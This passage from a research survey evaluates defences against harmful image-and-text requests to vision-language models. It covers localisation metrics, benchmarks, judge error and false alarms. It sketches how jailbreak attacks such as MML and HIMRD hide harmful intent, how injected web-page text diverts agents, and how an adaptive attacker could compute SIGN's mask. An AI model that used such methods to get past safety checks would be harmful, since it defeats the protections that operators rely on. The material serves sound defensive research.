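Zeroing the knife's token after two layers removes only 58% of the signal. The token at the wall's position carries the remaining 42%, so an accurate measure of influence may well mark the wall. Real encoders mix information far less evenly, and many tokens stay strongly linked to their own patch. A connector that merges several patches into one token would make the map even less precise.

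GuardAlign encodes each cropped patch separately, so its scores correspond to the marked areas, but they do not indicate what caused the VLM's answer.

In the papers' own examples, the tokens each method singles out do not always match the harmful object in the image. In an image of armed figures, Chen and colleagues found high scores on the figures and the smoke, but also on several background tokens. They suggest that some tokens score highly because they receive an excessive share of the model's attention, which may be unrelated to harm. With the photograph of a bomb, DTR gave high weights to the bomb and low weights to other parts of the image, so its map of suppressed tokens marks almost everything except the object a person would identify as the threat. When the same photograph came with a harmless question, most weights stayed high, so the map does depend on the request.

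The choice of layer also affects whether the map marks the dangerous object. In the SSU-Bench experiments, an edited region's tokens stopped affecting the verdict in deep layers, so a map from such a layer could leave the object unmarked even though the verdict depended on it.

Some of the attacks used to test GTM confined the optimised pixels to a square of 80 or 100 pixels at a fixed place, and GTM reduced their success rate to zero. Because the correct region was known exactly, these tests could also have shown how well influential tokens match image regions, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the masked tokens lay inside the square.

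## Testing whether the marked region is the right one

When a defence marks part of an image, an operator can check whether the region matches what people would mark, whether it caused the verdict, and whether it helps a human reviewer decide. The answers can differ. For example, a marked region may cover the peanuts in a photograph exactly, even though the verdict depended only on the word "allergy". Another may correctly identify the tablecloth as the cause of the verdict, which would show that the detector works badly.

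A fall in the attack success rate doesn't show that the defence marked the right region. The attack may have failed because of a safety instruction, or because the mask damaged the image regardless of where it fell. AMIA's random masks, for example, protected almost as well as its chosen ones. GuardAlign's plots show how far apart the scores of safe and unsafe patches are, but not how much of the harmful content the mask covers.

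### Overlap with what people mark

In an invented example, an image has 196 patches. An annotator marks 12 that show a hazard, and a detector flags 20. Nine patches appear in both sets.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged patches that the annotator also marked: 9/20 = 0.45.
- **Recall** is the share of the annotator's patches that the detector flagged: 9/12 = 0.75.
- **Intersection over union** (IoU) divides the shared patches by all the patches that either of them marked: 9/(12 + 20 − 9) = 9/23 ≈ 0.39.
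- **The pointing test** uses only the detector's highest-scoring patch and counts a hit if it lies in the annotated region.

A detector that flags the whole image gets a recall of 1, but its precision and IoU are both only 12/196 ≈ 0.06. Recall alone therefore cannot measure localisation. A detector can pass the pointing test with one well-placed patch, even if the other 19 cover faces and furniture. The test is also easier when the hazard is large. A random guess would succeed 6% of the time here, but half the time if the hazard filled half the image.

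IoU can penalise small errors heavily. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by half its width has an IoU of only 1/3, although a reviewer would probably still find the hazard. IoU may also be lower for maps made from visual tokens, because a token can carry information from outside its own patch.

Some papers use "localisation" to mean something other than overlap. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety*, trained a VLM to zoom in on small hazards. The training rewarded a crop if its CLIP similarity to a hazard word exceeded 0.4, so a crop of the wrong bottle could also earn the reward. The reported accuracy of 86.71% to 93.00% measures whether the VLM's answer names and explains the hazard, not whether the crop was in the right place.

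### Counting what a mask removes by mistake

Jing, Wang and colleagues, in *False Positives Matter*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, measure how much harmless content a defence marks. They study adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that an attacker adds to a scene to mislead a vision system, for instance so that it overlooks a pedestrian. (These differ from the image patches into which an encoder cuts a picture.) Their six measures are:

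- **Found:** the share of adversarial patches that the mask covers by at least half.
- **Coverage:** the average share of a found patch that the mask covers.
- **False pixels:** the share of all marked pixels that lie outside the adversarial patches.
- **False images:** the share of images in which the wrongly marked pixels exceed 10% of the correctly marked ones.
- **Mean IoU** and **mean precision:** the usual measures, averaged over images.

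In the invented example, 11 of the 20 marked patches are harmless, so the false share is 55%. Dividing by all 184 harmless patches would give only 6% and make the same mistake look minor. Jing and colleagues therefore divide by the marked area.

The table shows their results for adversarial patches that look like flowers. SATED is their own method, and all figures are percentages.

| Defence | Found | Coverage | False pixels | False images | Mean IoU | Mean precision |
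|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.11 | 76.02 | 3.44 | 5.90 | 3.26 | 57.93 |
| Jedi | 5.19 | 79.41 | 80.06 | 14.58 | 1.64 | 3.25 |
| PAD | 55.19 | 79.43 | 61.53 | 87.50 | 27.89 | 40.22 |
| NutNet | 85.42 | 83.15 | 63.61 | 99.65 | 37.74 | 44.79 |
| SATED | 84.82 | 86.54 | 1.35 | 1.04 | 83.77 | 96.57 |

NutNet and SATED found almost the same share of adversarial patches, but NutNet also marked harmless areas in nearly every image. SAC's low share of false marks means little because it found so few patches. The usual test of whether a defence harms ordinary performance would have missed much of this false marking. On clean images, PAD and NutNet each lowered the accuracy of Faster R-CNN, an object detector, only from 97.1% to 97.0%.

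SATED uses several pretrained models without further training. It gives a VLM a written description of adversarial patches and prompts it to scan the image for them. The VLM then checks whether each suspicious object fits its surroundings and reconsiders those that do. A segmentation model outlines the remaining objects, and an image generator paints over them. For one kind of adversarial patch, checking objects against their surroundings cut the share of images with false marks from 1.74% to 0.35%.

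That check would fail for cross-modal harm. Crushed peanuts belong on a bowl of noodles, so SATED's reasoning would clear them.

The false share of marked pixels, coverage, mean IoU and mean precision would still work for any hazard once someone has drawn the right region. The 10% rule would need loosening for coarse maps, since one wrong patch alongside nine correct ones already makes up 10% of the marked area. Covering half the region is also a doubtful standard when the hazard depends on meaning, because a box can cover half a medicine label and miss the name of the drug. An operator would also need the false-image rate on harmless requests, where every marked region is a mistake.

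The correct region is harder to transfer, because an adversarial patch should be marked whatever the user asks, while a bottle of tablets is a threat only when paired with some questions.

### Removing the region to see if the verdict changes

A mask can match the annotation perfectly even if the region it marks did not cause the verdict. Deletion tests check whether it did by removing parts of the image. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes removing pixels in order of their importance on the saliency map, starting with the most important, and plotting the model's probability against the share of pixels removed. A smaller area under this curve is better because it means the probability fell quickly. Insertion tests instead add the most important pixels to an empty image.

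Suppose the probability of "harmful" is 0.9 for the full image, 0.3 with half of it removed and 0.1 with all of it removed. The area under the probability curve is 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.3)/2 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.40. If removing random pixels instead leaves the probability at 0.7 halfway through, the area is 0.60. The map's area is lower, so the pixels marked by the map matter more than average.

Comparison with random removal is essential. *EvalAttAI* (2023) counts a map as good only if removing the region it marks lowers accuracy significantly faster than random removal does. Many maps may not pass this test. On an image classifier, *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) found the deletion measure uninformative in most cases because most methods did no better than a random mask.

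Safety defences often produce a single mask instead of a ranking of patches. An operator can test the mask by blacking out the region it marks and comparing the effect with that of blacking out random regions of the same size and shape. Shape matters because a solid block can hide an object that scattered squares would leave recognisable. Suppose blacking out the 20 flagged patches lowers a harm score from 0.90 to 0.40. If the random regions lower it to 0.80 on average, the choice of region accounts for 0.40 of the 0.50 drop. If they lower it to 0.45, the choice of region accounts for only 0.05.

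Masking is often criticised for creating images unlike any the model has seen. *EvalAttAI* points out that models do not learn to interpret missing pixels, and *Poly-CAM* (2022) warns that both deletion and insertion tend to produce such outliers. The verdict may therefore change because part of the image is blacked out, not because the hazard is gone. Masking random regions controls for this only in part, since covering the main object may confuse a model more than covering a wall. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) instead changes all the pixels slightly, which keeps the image closer to a natural one. But such slight changes do not show what the model would decide without the hazard.

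A realistic edit comes closer, such as replacing the crushed peanuts with sesame seeds and leaving the noodles, bowl and table as they were. In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such edits to build HomeSafe, a dataset for household robots. They edited photographs of real rooms to create a hazard for an ordinary instruction, and for many of them also made a safe version with the same instruction. For instance, heating food in a microwave is dangerous if the bowl is metal but not if it is ceramic. HomeSafe contains 10,257 unsafe and 5,710 safe scenarios, with separate boxes for the object the robot should handle and for nearby objects that make the task dangerous.

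Editing software can leave traces or change more than intended. In most of SSU-Bench's image pairs, it also changed parts of the image outside the marked region. A useful control would be to edit an irrelevant object of similar size with the same software. If the verdict changes when the peanuts become sesame seeds but not when a fork becomes a spoon, the verdict probably depends on the peanuts.

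### The region depends on the request

For cross-modal harm, annotators cannot mark the right region from the photograph alone. They need a definition that includes the request. Let y(x, q) be the correct verdict on image x with request q. The relevant region R is the smallest part of x for which a realistic change, giving a new image x′, reverses the correct verdict while the text stays the same:

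y(x′, q) ≠ y(x, q).

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues give the example of a street with a traffic light and the question "Can I cross now?" If the pedestrian light changes from red to green and no traffic is coming, the correct answer changes from no to yes, so the light is the relevant region. If the user asks whether the bakery across the street is open, the relevant region is the sign on its door.

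The definition uses the correct verdict, not the model's, so it identifies the region that should affect the verdict. Making the same edit and running the model again shows whether the model's verdict depends on that region.

Some scenes have more than one relevant region, or a region that is easy to overlook. When the light is red and a lorry is approaching, changing only one of them leaves the crossing dangerous, so the region includes both. When a user asks whether two pictured cleaning products can be mixed, replacing either bottle may make the answer yes, so a fair test would accept a mark on either bottle or on both. If a balcony has no railing, the relevant region is the empty space where the railing should be, which few annotators would mark without this definition.

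Deletion tests are more suitable for optimised pixel patterns because they measure what influenced the model, not what the correct verdict depends on. If a user openly asks for help with a crime and attaches a landscape containing such a pattern, the correct verdict is the same with or without the pattern.

Using one photograph with two requests also reveals whether a map takes the request into account. Let A be the pedestrian light, B the bakery sign and M a map that stays the same for both questions. A and B do not overlap, and the union of M with either region is at least as large as M. Therefore,

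IoU(M, A) + IoU(M, B) ≤ (|M ∩ A| + |M ∩ B|) / |M| ≤ 1.

GuardAlign's detector produces the same mask for every question, so its average IoU over the two questions cannot exceed 0.5, while a detector whose mask depends on the question can reach 1.

### Scoring the verdict and the box together

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested request-relative localisation on web pages used by agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a website for a user. An attacker can place text on a page that diverts the agent from the user's instruction. A VLM acting as a guard receives the instruction and a screenshot, decides whether any text on the page conflicts with the instruction, and marks any such text with a box.

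The benchmark has 9,954 pairs of instructions and screenshots. Software drew the added text onto real pages, so the correct box is known exactly. For 6,168 of the attacks, Lee and Choi also made a harmless twin, with text that agrees with the instruction in the same place and style. A guard that reacts only to suspicious-looking text will wrongly flag the twin.

The main score is the share of all attacks that the guard both detects and marks with an IoU of at least 0.3. Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout were almost equal at detection, with average precision (a summary of precision across all thresholds) of 0.752 and 0.751, but Qwen3-VL-8B reached 42.6% on the main score and Llama-4-Scout only 4.7%.

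Scoring boxes only for caught attacks can also mislead. Qwen3-VL-32B placed 94.0% of those boxes correctly, but its joint score was 45.3%, which means it caught only about 48% of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna placed 88.6% correctly but had a higher joint score of 64.0%.

Lee and Choi then checked whether the verdict depended on how the marked text related to the instruction. They wrote a new instruction requesting exactly the command that the guard had quoted as evidence, and had the model judge the two texts again. GPT-5.6 Luna stopped flagging the command in 99.9% of cases, but Qwen3-VL-32B did so in only 58.7%. A model can therefore mark the right region but judge its text without properly comparing it with the request.

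Their study also includes ReadGate, a training-free repair for badly placed boxes. It draws the guard's box on the page and has the same model transcribe the text inside, without showing it the earlier quotation. If the transcription does not match the quotation closely enough, ReadGate searches the page for the quoted text and draws a new box. This improves localisation without changing any verdict, but it works only for written threats and cannot correct a wrong quotation.

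### EviSafe tests the reasons in words

*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) examines whether a VLM can name the evidence for a safe response and whether its behaviour changes when that evidence changes. The benchmark has 1,181 image-and-text scenarios, of which 849 are unsafe and 332 are safe, and 2,452 counterfactual variants. The scenarios come from seven public datasets, including MM-SafetyBench, VLSBench and SPA-VL.

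The correct decision for each scenario is to answer, answer with caution, warn or refuse. Annotations describe the relevant evidence in the text and in the image, how the two are related, and what a safe response should do. They also give the source of the risk, which in 489 scenarios is the user's text combined with an object or writing in the image.

Li and Liu test each VLM in three ways. It answers the original request normally, reports its decision and evidence without answering, and then answers one to three variants of the request. GPT-5.4 compares the results with the annotations, and Li and Liu compute nine measures:

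- **Natural accuracy:** the share of ordinary answers that match the correct decision under a rule based on severity.
- **Report accuracy:** the same as natural accuracy, but for the decision in the evidence report.
- **Unsafe compliance:** the share of unsafe scenarios that the model answers, with or without caution, instead of warning or refusing. Lower is better.
- **Variant accuracy:** the share of answers to variants that match the variant's own correct decision.
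- **Unsafe to safe:** the share of variants without the original hazard for which the model treated the original as unsafe and the variant as safe.
- **Risk source:** the share of reports that name the right type of source.
- **Evidence score:** the average over the four evidence fields, with 1 for a correct field, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for an incorrect one.
- **Strict consistency:** the share of scenarios in which the natural decision, the risk source and all four fields are correct.
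- **Relaxed consistency:** the same, except that the evidence may be partly correct. The relation and at least three fields must earn some credit, and the average must be at least 0.5.

A report with two correct fields, one partly correct and one incorrect scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625. If the decision, the risk source and the relation field meet the other requirements, the report passes the relaxed test but not the strict one.

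All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Natural accuracy | Report accuracy | Unsafe compliance | Variant accuracy | Unsafe to safe | Risk source | Evidence score | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.2 | 36.5 | 55.9 | 76.7 | 39.9 | 13.6 | 46.1 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.8 | 55.4 | 32.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 36.1 | 60.2 | 0.8 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.3 | 42.0 | 34.0 | 74.7 | 55.2 | 43.8 | 62.6 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
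| InternVL3-8B | 33.4 | 33.2 | 62.9 | 75.9 | 33.4 | 25.0 | 53.2 | 2.1 | 9.8 |
| InternVL3-14B | 35.6 | 45.2 | 60.2 | 75.7 | 35.2 | 40.3 | 56.0 | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 27.6 | 15.2 | 67.7 | 74.0 | 30.4 | 16.6 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.3 | 39.7 | 42.7 | 74.1 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 66.8 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.0 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 77.2 | 41.0 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 9.5 | 29.3 |
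| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5 | 51.0 | 20.7 | 68.2 | 58.4 | 50.8 | 75.1 | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 31.0 | 51.1 | 61.1 | 74.6 | 35.6 | 47.1 | 69.9 | 4.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.9 | 51.1 | 38.7 | 80.2 | 55.2 | 48.0 | 71.9 | 9.0 | 25.6 |

The models were much better at identifying visual and textual evidence than at connecting the two. They averaged 71.1 on visual evidence and 71.4 on textual evidence, but only 43.6 on the relation between them. For cross-modal harm, a model may therefore fail to understand why an object matters even when the box is around the right one. Of all 12,459 judged records, 29.8% had a correct decision without adequate evidence, and only 9.8% had both a correct decision and adequate evidence.

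The unsafe-to-safe rate depends on how often a model recognises the original as unsafe and how often it then changes to a safe response for the matching variant. Li and Liu also report these two figures separately. Claude Opus 4.6 treated 77.9% of the relevant originals as unsafe and changed to a safe response for 74.9% of the matching variants, for an unsafe-to-safe rate of 58.4%. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision recognised only 37.0% of the originals as unsafe but changed to a safe response for 96.4% of the matching variants. A model that treats most requests as safe can easily achieve a high rate of change.

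A good model must also keep its decision when an edit does not affect safety. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst on these pairs of original and edited inputs, getting both decisions right in 62.4% of them, compared with 81.8% for Qwen3-VL-235B. Counterfactual tests therefore need edits that do not affect safety as well as edits that remove the hazard.

EviSafe does not test localisation directly, because its annotations describe the evidence in words and have no boxes. GPT-5.4 judges the reports without access to the images, so it can check the reports only against the written annotations, which it also produced. People reviewed only the 64 flagged scenarios and a small sample of the others. On 200 judged records, GPT-5.4 agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of natural decisions and 84.3% of evidence fields. This agreement supports using GPT-5.4 as a judge but does not test whether the annotations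 fit the images.

Only 903 of the variants change the image, and 316 of those change the wider scene or context, where editing errors are more likely. The 547 that alter writing or a single object would be the best starting point for a localisation test. Someone could draw a box around each edit and compare the box with the region a defence marks.

### Whether the map helps a reviewer

A brief literature search found no study of whether maps of harmful regions help human moderators. The closest evidence is about written explanations. In a user study, *BiasX* (2023) found that explanations of implied social bias helped people judge difficult toxic posts but made them considerably slower. Explanations written by experts helped more than those generated by AI.

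Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, designed experiments with blurred images to find out how little of a disturbing image reviewers need to see to classify it correctly. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) notes that blurring often hides what a moderator needs to know and can strain the eyes. A map could let a moderator see the relevant part clearly while the rest stays blurred, but if the map marked the wrong region, the blur would hide the content that could reveal the mistake.

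*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) describes safety models that correctly call content harmful but name the wrong target in their explanations, and others that mention objects the image does not contain. A reviewer who trusts such an explanation could approve the right decision for the wrong reason, or miss a false alarm.

A trial could show one group of reviewers only the detector's verdict, a second group the verdict with its map, and a third group the verdict with a randomly placed region of the same size. It should measure reviewers' accuracy and time, and include enough wrong verdicts to show whether a map makes them too willing to agree with the detector. For cross-modal harm, the map should probably highlight words as well. For example, if the image shows noodles and the text mentions a guest's peanut allergy, a reviewer needs to notice both to recognise the danger.

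## Attackers, false alarms and running cost

Reviewers can study a marked region only if the defence sends them a manageable number of requests. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to that number because benchmarks usually contain a fixed list of attacks and a far larger share of harmful requests than ordinary traffic. In deployment, attackers change their approach after a refusal, almost all users mean no harm, and every extra model run adds to the operator's costs. A deployment test measures the defence under these conditions.

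### One toolbox for attacks and defences

Researchers usually test defences with their own choice of attacks, models and judges, which makes results hard to compare across papers. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 attack methods and 15 defences in one toolbox. Its test prompts cover nine areas of risk with 50 subcategories, and are phrased as requests for advice, commands or statements. GPT-4o wrote the texts, with another model as a fallback, and an image generator made a picture from each text's key words.

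Some of the attacks use optimised pixel patterns, harmful writing or harmful scenes. Others spread the harm across image and text. CS-DJ scatters the model's attention, MML encodes the request for the model to decode, and HIMRD divides the harmful intent between image and text.

The study covers 18 models, ten open and eight closed. The published tables report results for 16 of them under eight black-box attacks. The other two are presumably MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, which appear in separate tests.

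A judge gives each answer three scores: harmfulness from 1 to 10, fulfilment of the request from 1 to 5, and detail from 1 to 5. An attack succeeds only if all three are at least 3. An answer with scores of 7, 4 and 2 describes something dangerous too vaguely to be useful, so the attack counts as a failure. This rule produces lower success rates than a safe-or-unsafe label. The strongest white-box attack on MiniGPT-4 succeeded in 62.9% of cases, and the average detail score was only 2.87. Jia and colleagues point out that a vague answer may reflect either caution or a lack of ability.

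The detail score alone does not measure danger. Under CS-DJ, GPT-5 averaged 3.89 for detail although only 9.7% of the attacks succeeded, presumably because it wrote long but safe answers.

As printed, the formula for the harmfulness score uses only the model's answer, so it can miss cross-modal harm. For example, a friendly card inviting the guest with the peanut allergy to try the noodles would get the lowest score and count as a successful defence.

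### How the defences rank

The main defence comparison uses GPT-4o and four attacks. The table gives attack success rates in per cent and each defence's average and highest rate, calculated from the four results.

| Defence | What it does | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.00 | 9.67 | 56.60 | 12.87 | 25.5 | 56.60 |
| QGuard | Screens the request | 18.67 | 2.60 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 5.6 | 18.67 |
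| MLLM-Protector | Checks and rewrites the answer | 14.87 | 4.60 | 0.27 | 3.73 | 5.9 | 14.87 |
| AdaShield-S | Adds a fixed warning | 9.07 | 1.27 | 37.93 | 1.40 | 12.4 | 37.93 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Checks the answer | 18.40 | 8.53 | 19.93 | 7.60 | 13.6 | 19.93 |
| ECSO | Checks the answer, then replaces the image with a description | 13.20 | 8.27 | 27.47 | 5.67 | 13.7 | 27.47 |
| DPS | Adds checks on partial views of the image | 10.47 | 3.13 | 42.13 | 5.00 | 15.2 | 42.13 |
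| Uniguard | Purifies the input | 3.53 | 6.33 | 49.53 | 3.87 | 15.8 | 49.53 |
| CIDER | Compares image and text before and after denoising | 3.20 | 9.20 | 55.47 | 10.13 | 19.5 | 55.47 |
| JailGuard | Compares answers to altered requests | 3.13 | 9.13 | 56.13 | 10.07 | 19.6 | 56.13 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Screens the request | 19.07 | 8.47 | 55.60 | 3.00 | 21.5 | 55.60 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Screens the request | 21.60 | 9.40 | 55.67 | 1.27 | 22.0 | 55.67 |
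| ShieldLM | Checks the answer | 21.07 | 9.07 | 56.27 | 7.20 | 23.4 | 56.27 |
| LlavaGuard | Screens the request | 21.40 | 9.20 | 56.27 | 12.13 | 24.8 | 56.27 |

The ranking of the defences varies greatly between attacks. JailGuard and CIDER do best against CS-DJ but hardly affect MML. Six of the 13 defences lower MML's success rate by only about one percentage point or less. Jia and colleagues describe attack success rates under ShieldLM as consistently low, at about 8% to 21%, but their table gives 56.27% for MML.

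QGuard and MLLM-Protector stop almost all MML attacks. If each rate covers 1,500 requests, as seems likely from the percentages, QGuard let only two of these attacks through. But the comparison includes no harmless requests, so QGuard may block anything that looks encoded, harmful or not.

MLLM-Protector's result fits the idea that harmful intent hidden in a request is often explicit in a harmful answer. But ShieldLM also checks the answer and missed nearly all the MML attacks, so checking the answer is not enough by itself.

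HIMRD is the attack closest to cross-modal harm. QGuard, Llama Guard 4 and AdaShield-S each reduced its success rate to below 1.5%, which is encouraging for such simple methods. However, HIMRD takes an openly harmful intent and hides it, so traces of it may remain in the image or the text. There are fewer such traces in an ordinary photograph of tablets paired with an ordinary question about taste.

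Two defences inside the model also did well against HIMRD on LLaVA-1.5. Fine-tuning on the VLGuard safety data cut the attack's success rate from 20.2% to 1.2%. CoCa, a training-free method that adjusts next-token scores by comparing them with and without a safety instruction, cut it to 0.3%. Jia and colleagues list HiddenDetect among the implemented defences but give no result for it.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model did not understand the attack. MML succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on DeepSeek-VL2, but the model's answers scored an average of 1.19 out of 5 for fulfilling the request, so it probably could not decode the requests. A defence tested only on such a model would appear to stop MML even if it did nothing.

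### Attackers who know the defence

Testing a defence on a fixed set of attacks usually overstates its robustness because the attacks were not designed against that defence. A real attacker can choose whatever works. The four attacks in the table succeed against AdaShield-S 12.4% of the time on average, but an attacker who tries all four and settles on MML succeeds 37.9% of the time.

Attackers can also try again. If each new version of a request has a 1% chance of success and the chances are independent, 100 attempts give

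1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Blocking an account after several refusals may therefore protect a service as much as a better detector would.

An adaptive test should let the attacker know how the defence works, including its auxiliary models, prompts and thresholds. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker should know how it makes them but not their outcome for a particular request. The attacker should be free to change the image, the text or both. Li and colleagues explain in their survey that designers of a multimodal defence cannot assume they know which input an attacker has manipulated. For an open model, the attacker should have access to weights and gradients. For a closed service, testers can limit the attacker to queries, but should report how many they allow.

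An input that gets past the detector should count as a successful attack only if the VLM then gives a harmful answer, because changes that fool the detector may also make the request unintelligible.

Researchers have tested some defences against adaptive attacks. PDA remained accurate when Xu and colleagues optimised pixel patterns against it, but that test measured whether answers were correct rather than whether they were safe. Qi and colleagues report that adaptive attacks on VLMShield succeeded in at most 1.41% of cases. VLMShield is a trained detector, so this result does not carry over to training-free methods that also use CLIP. GuardAlign's main tests and those of Jia and colleagues used existing kinds of attack that were not designed to defeat the defence.

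### SIGN and the predictability of its mask

SIGN illustrates why it matters what an attacker knows. *Structure-Guided Visual Perturbation Neutralization for LVLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to remove optimised pixel patterns while changing the image very little.

They found that a VLM's image encoder responds more strongly at some patch positions than at others, whatever the picture shows. SIGN measures this tendency once, by averaging the length of the encoder's vectors at each position over all layers and a set of unlabelled images. For a new image, it gives each pixel u the score

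q(u) = λP(u) + (1 − λ)A(u),

where P(u) is the encoder's usual response at that position, A(u) is the pixel's difference from the median of its neighbours, and λ sets the balance. With λ = 0.3, a pixel with P = 0.2 and A = 0.8 scores 0.62, and one with the two values reversed scores 0.38. SIGN replaces about 0.5% of the pixels, chosen from those with the highest scores, with the average of their unselected neighbours. A limit on the number of changes in each small area keeps them spread out.

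Across six models, SIGN stopped an average of more than 87% of attacks that aimed to obtain harmful answers, cause endless repetition or make the model misidentify the picture. SIGN does not change the meaning of an ordinary photograph, so it cannot help with the sleeping tablet or peanut cases.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test SIGN exhaustively against adaptive attackers. They argue that attacks would be difficult because the selected pixels differ from image to image. But an attacker with access to the encoder could calculate the same scores. This is easier because the encoder's response pattern is stable, and an estimate from ten unlabelled images had a cosine similarity of 0.928 to one from 200. An adaptive test would show whether an attacker can build a pattern that survives the replacement.

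### When judges disagree

Attack success rates also depend on who or what judges the answers. The table shows three results for harmful writing in images on undefended LLaVA-1.5.

| Test | What counts as a successful attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GuardAlign | A safety model labels the answer unsafe | 58.6% |
| AMIA | A language model rates its harm above 3 out of 5 | 16.0% |
| OmniSafeBench-MM | Harm, fulfilment and detail all score at least 3 | 15.5% |

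OmniSafeBench-MM also uses its own requests, but the gap between the other two results suggests that the judging rule matters a lot. With the same defence and test set, GuardAlign's rate on SPA-VL roughly tripled when Zhu and colleagues judged responses by looking for refusal phrases instead of using a safety model.

Judge errors matter most when a defence works well. Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of safe answers as unsafe and 5% of unsafe answers as safe. If 4% of the answers are really unsafe, it reports

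0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.6%.

If a better defence halves the true rate of unsafe answers to 2%, the rate measured by the judge falls by only about a fifth, to 6.8%. An error rate of 5% is not pessimistic, since GPT-5.4 disagreed with human annotators on 7.5% of the decisions they checked in EviSafe.

Errors are harder to notice when the defence and the judge use the same model. DefenSee uses GPT-4o both to describe the picture and as one of its two judges. If GPT-4o misses a detail in the picture, such as peanuts, it may miss it again when judging the answer. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample of the answers judged safe as well as those judged unsafe. The SIGN paper used GPT-5.5 as the main judge and then verified results by hand, while Jia and colleagues report no comparison between their judge and human ratings.

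### Ninety real alarms among five thousand

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful requests and flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 harmless requests | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged requests are harmful, or about 1.8%. If a reviewer needs one minute for each, checking them all takes about 85 hours.

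The same detector would seem excellent on a balanced benchmark, because a larger share of the requests would be harmful. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, it would raise 90 correct alarms and five false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be correct.

For half of the service's flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 90/99,900, or about 0.09%. Many test sets are too small to measure such a rate. With DefenSee's 218 harmless requests, for example, a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.46%. Even with no false alarms, a test would need about 3,300 harmless requests to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.09%.

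### Refusing harmless requests

Most published false-positive rates are far above 0.09%. The table applies several of them to the 99,900 harmless requests.

| Defence | Harmless requests flagged or refused in tests | Equivalent in the service |
|---|---|---|
| VLMShield | 0% to 3.67% | Up to about 3,700 |
| ECSO | Less than 4% | Fewer than 4,000 |
| DefenSee | About 12% to 14% | About 12,000 to 14,000 |
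| AdaShield-A | 13% to 28% | About 13,000 to 28,000 |
| MCD | 15.2% to 24.2% | About 15,200 to 24,200 |

The tests used different models and different harmless requests, so the table is not a fair ranking of the defences. MCD's harmless requests, for example, included some meant to sound alarming. An operator's false-alarm rate could be much lower if most users ask about holiday photographs, or higher if many ask about medicines.

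Defences that change a request instead of blocking it can make ordinary answers worse. With GuardAlign, however, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MMBench rose from 64.60 to 65.68, and its helpfulness rating on SPA-VL rose from 7.64 to 8.63. SIGN lowered success on ordinary image tasks by at most half a percentage point on average.

These results are reassuring, but they do not measure over-refusal well, because general visual tests contain few safe requests that sound dangerous, such as a patient asking how many of the pictured tablets it is safe to take. MOSSBench was designed to test whether models wrongly refuse such requests. An operator should also test with real requests from the service, especially from groups whose ordinary questions involve drugs, weapons or injuries.

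### Probes on new images and new benchmarks

The shortcut audit by Zhang and colleagues shows how a detector with good benchmark scores can fail when the data change. For the screening tests, they fitted linear probes to the visual tokens that a VLM already computes when it processes a request. They compared these cached probes with a safety pass, in which the VLM processes the request again with safety instructions and another linear probe is applied to its internal state.

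The thresholds were set to target a 5% false-positive rate, and no test photograph appeared in training. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests caught, then the false-positive rate.

| Model and benchmark | Cached probe | Safety pass |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VSCBench | 41.3% / 3.0% | 52.9% / 2.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MSSBench | 29.9% / 2.2% | 55.8% / 3.3% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, VSCBench | 34.9% / 2.4% | 10.1% / 5.4% |
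| SmolVLM2-2.2B, MSSBench | 40.3% / 6.7% | 26.0% / 3.3% |

The cached probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90 in these tests but missed most of the harmful requests. AUROC covers all thresholds, including those that produce far more false alarms than an operator could accept. The safety pass was better on Qwen3-VL but worse on the smaller model, so an extra run does not guarantee better detection.

The probes did much worse when the team fitted them on one benchmark and used them on the other, with AUROC falling to between 0.48 and 0.67. Probes fitted on MSSBench and used on VSCBench flagged 55.0% to 79.5% of the harmless requests, although their thresholds had been set to flag 5%.

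A new threshold can fix the second problem but not the first. Suppose two harmless requests score 0.1 and 0.2 on the old data, two harmful ones score 0.6 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.5. If all the scores rise by 0.5 on the new data, the detector flags all four, but a new threshold of 0.9 separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones again.

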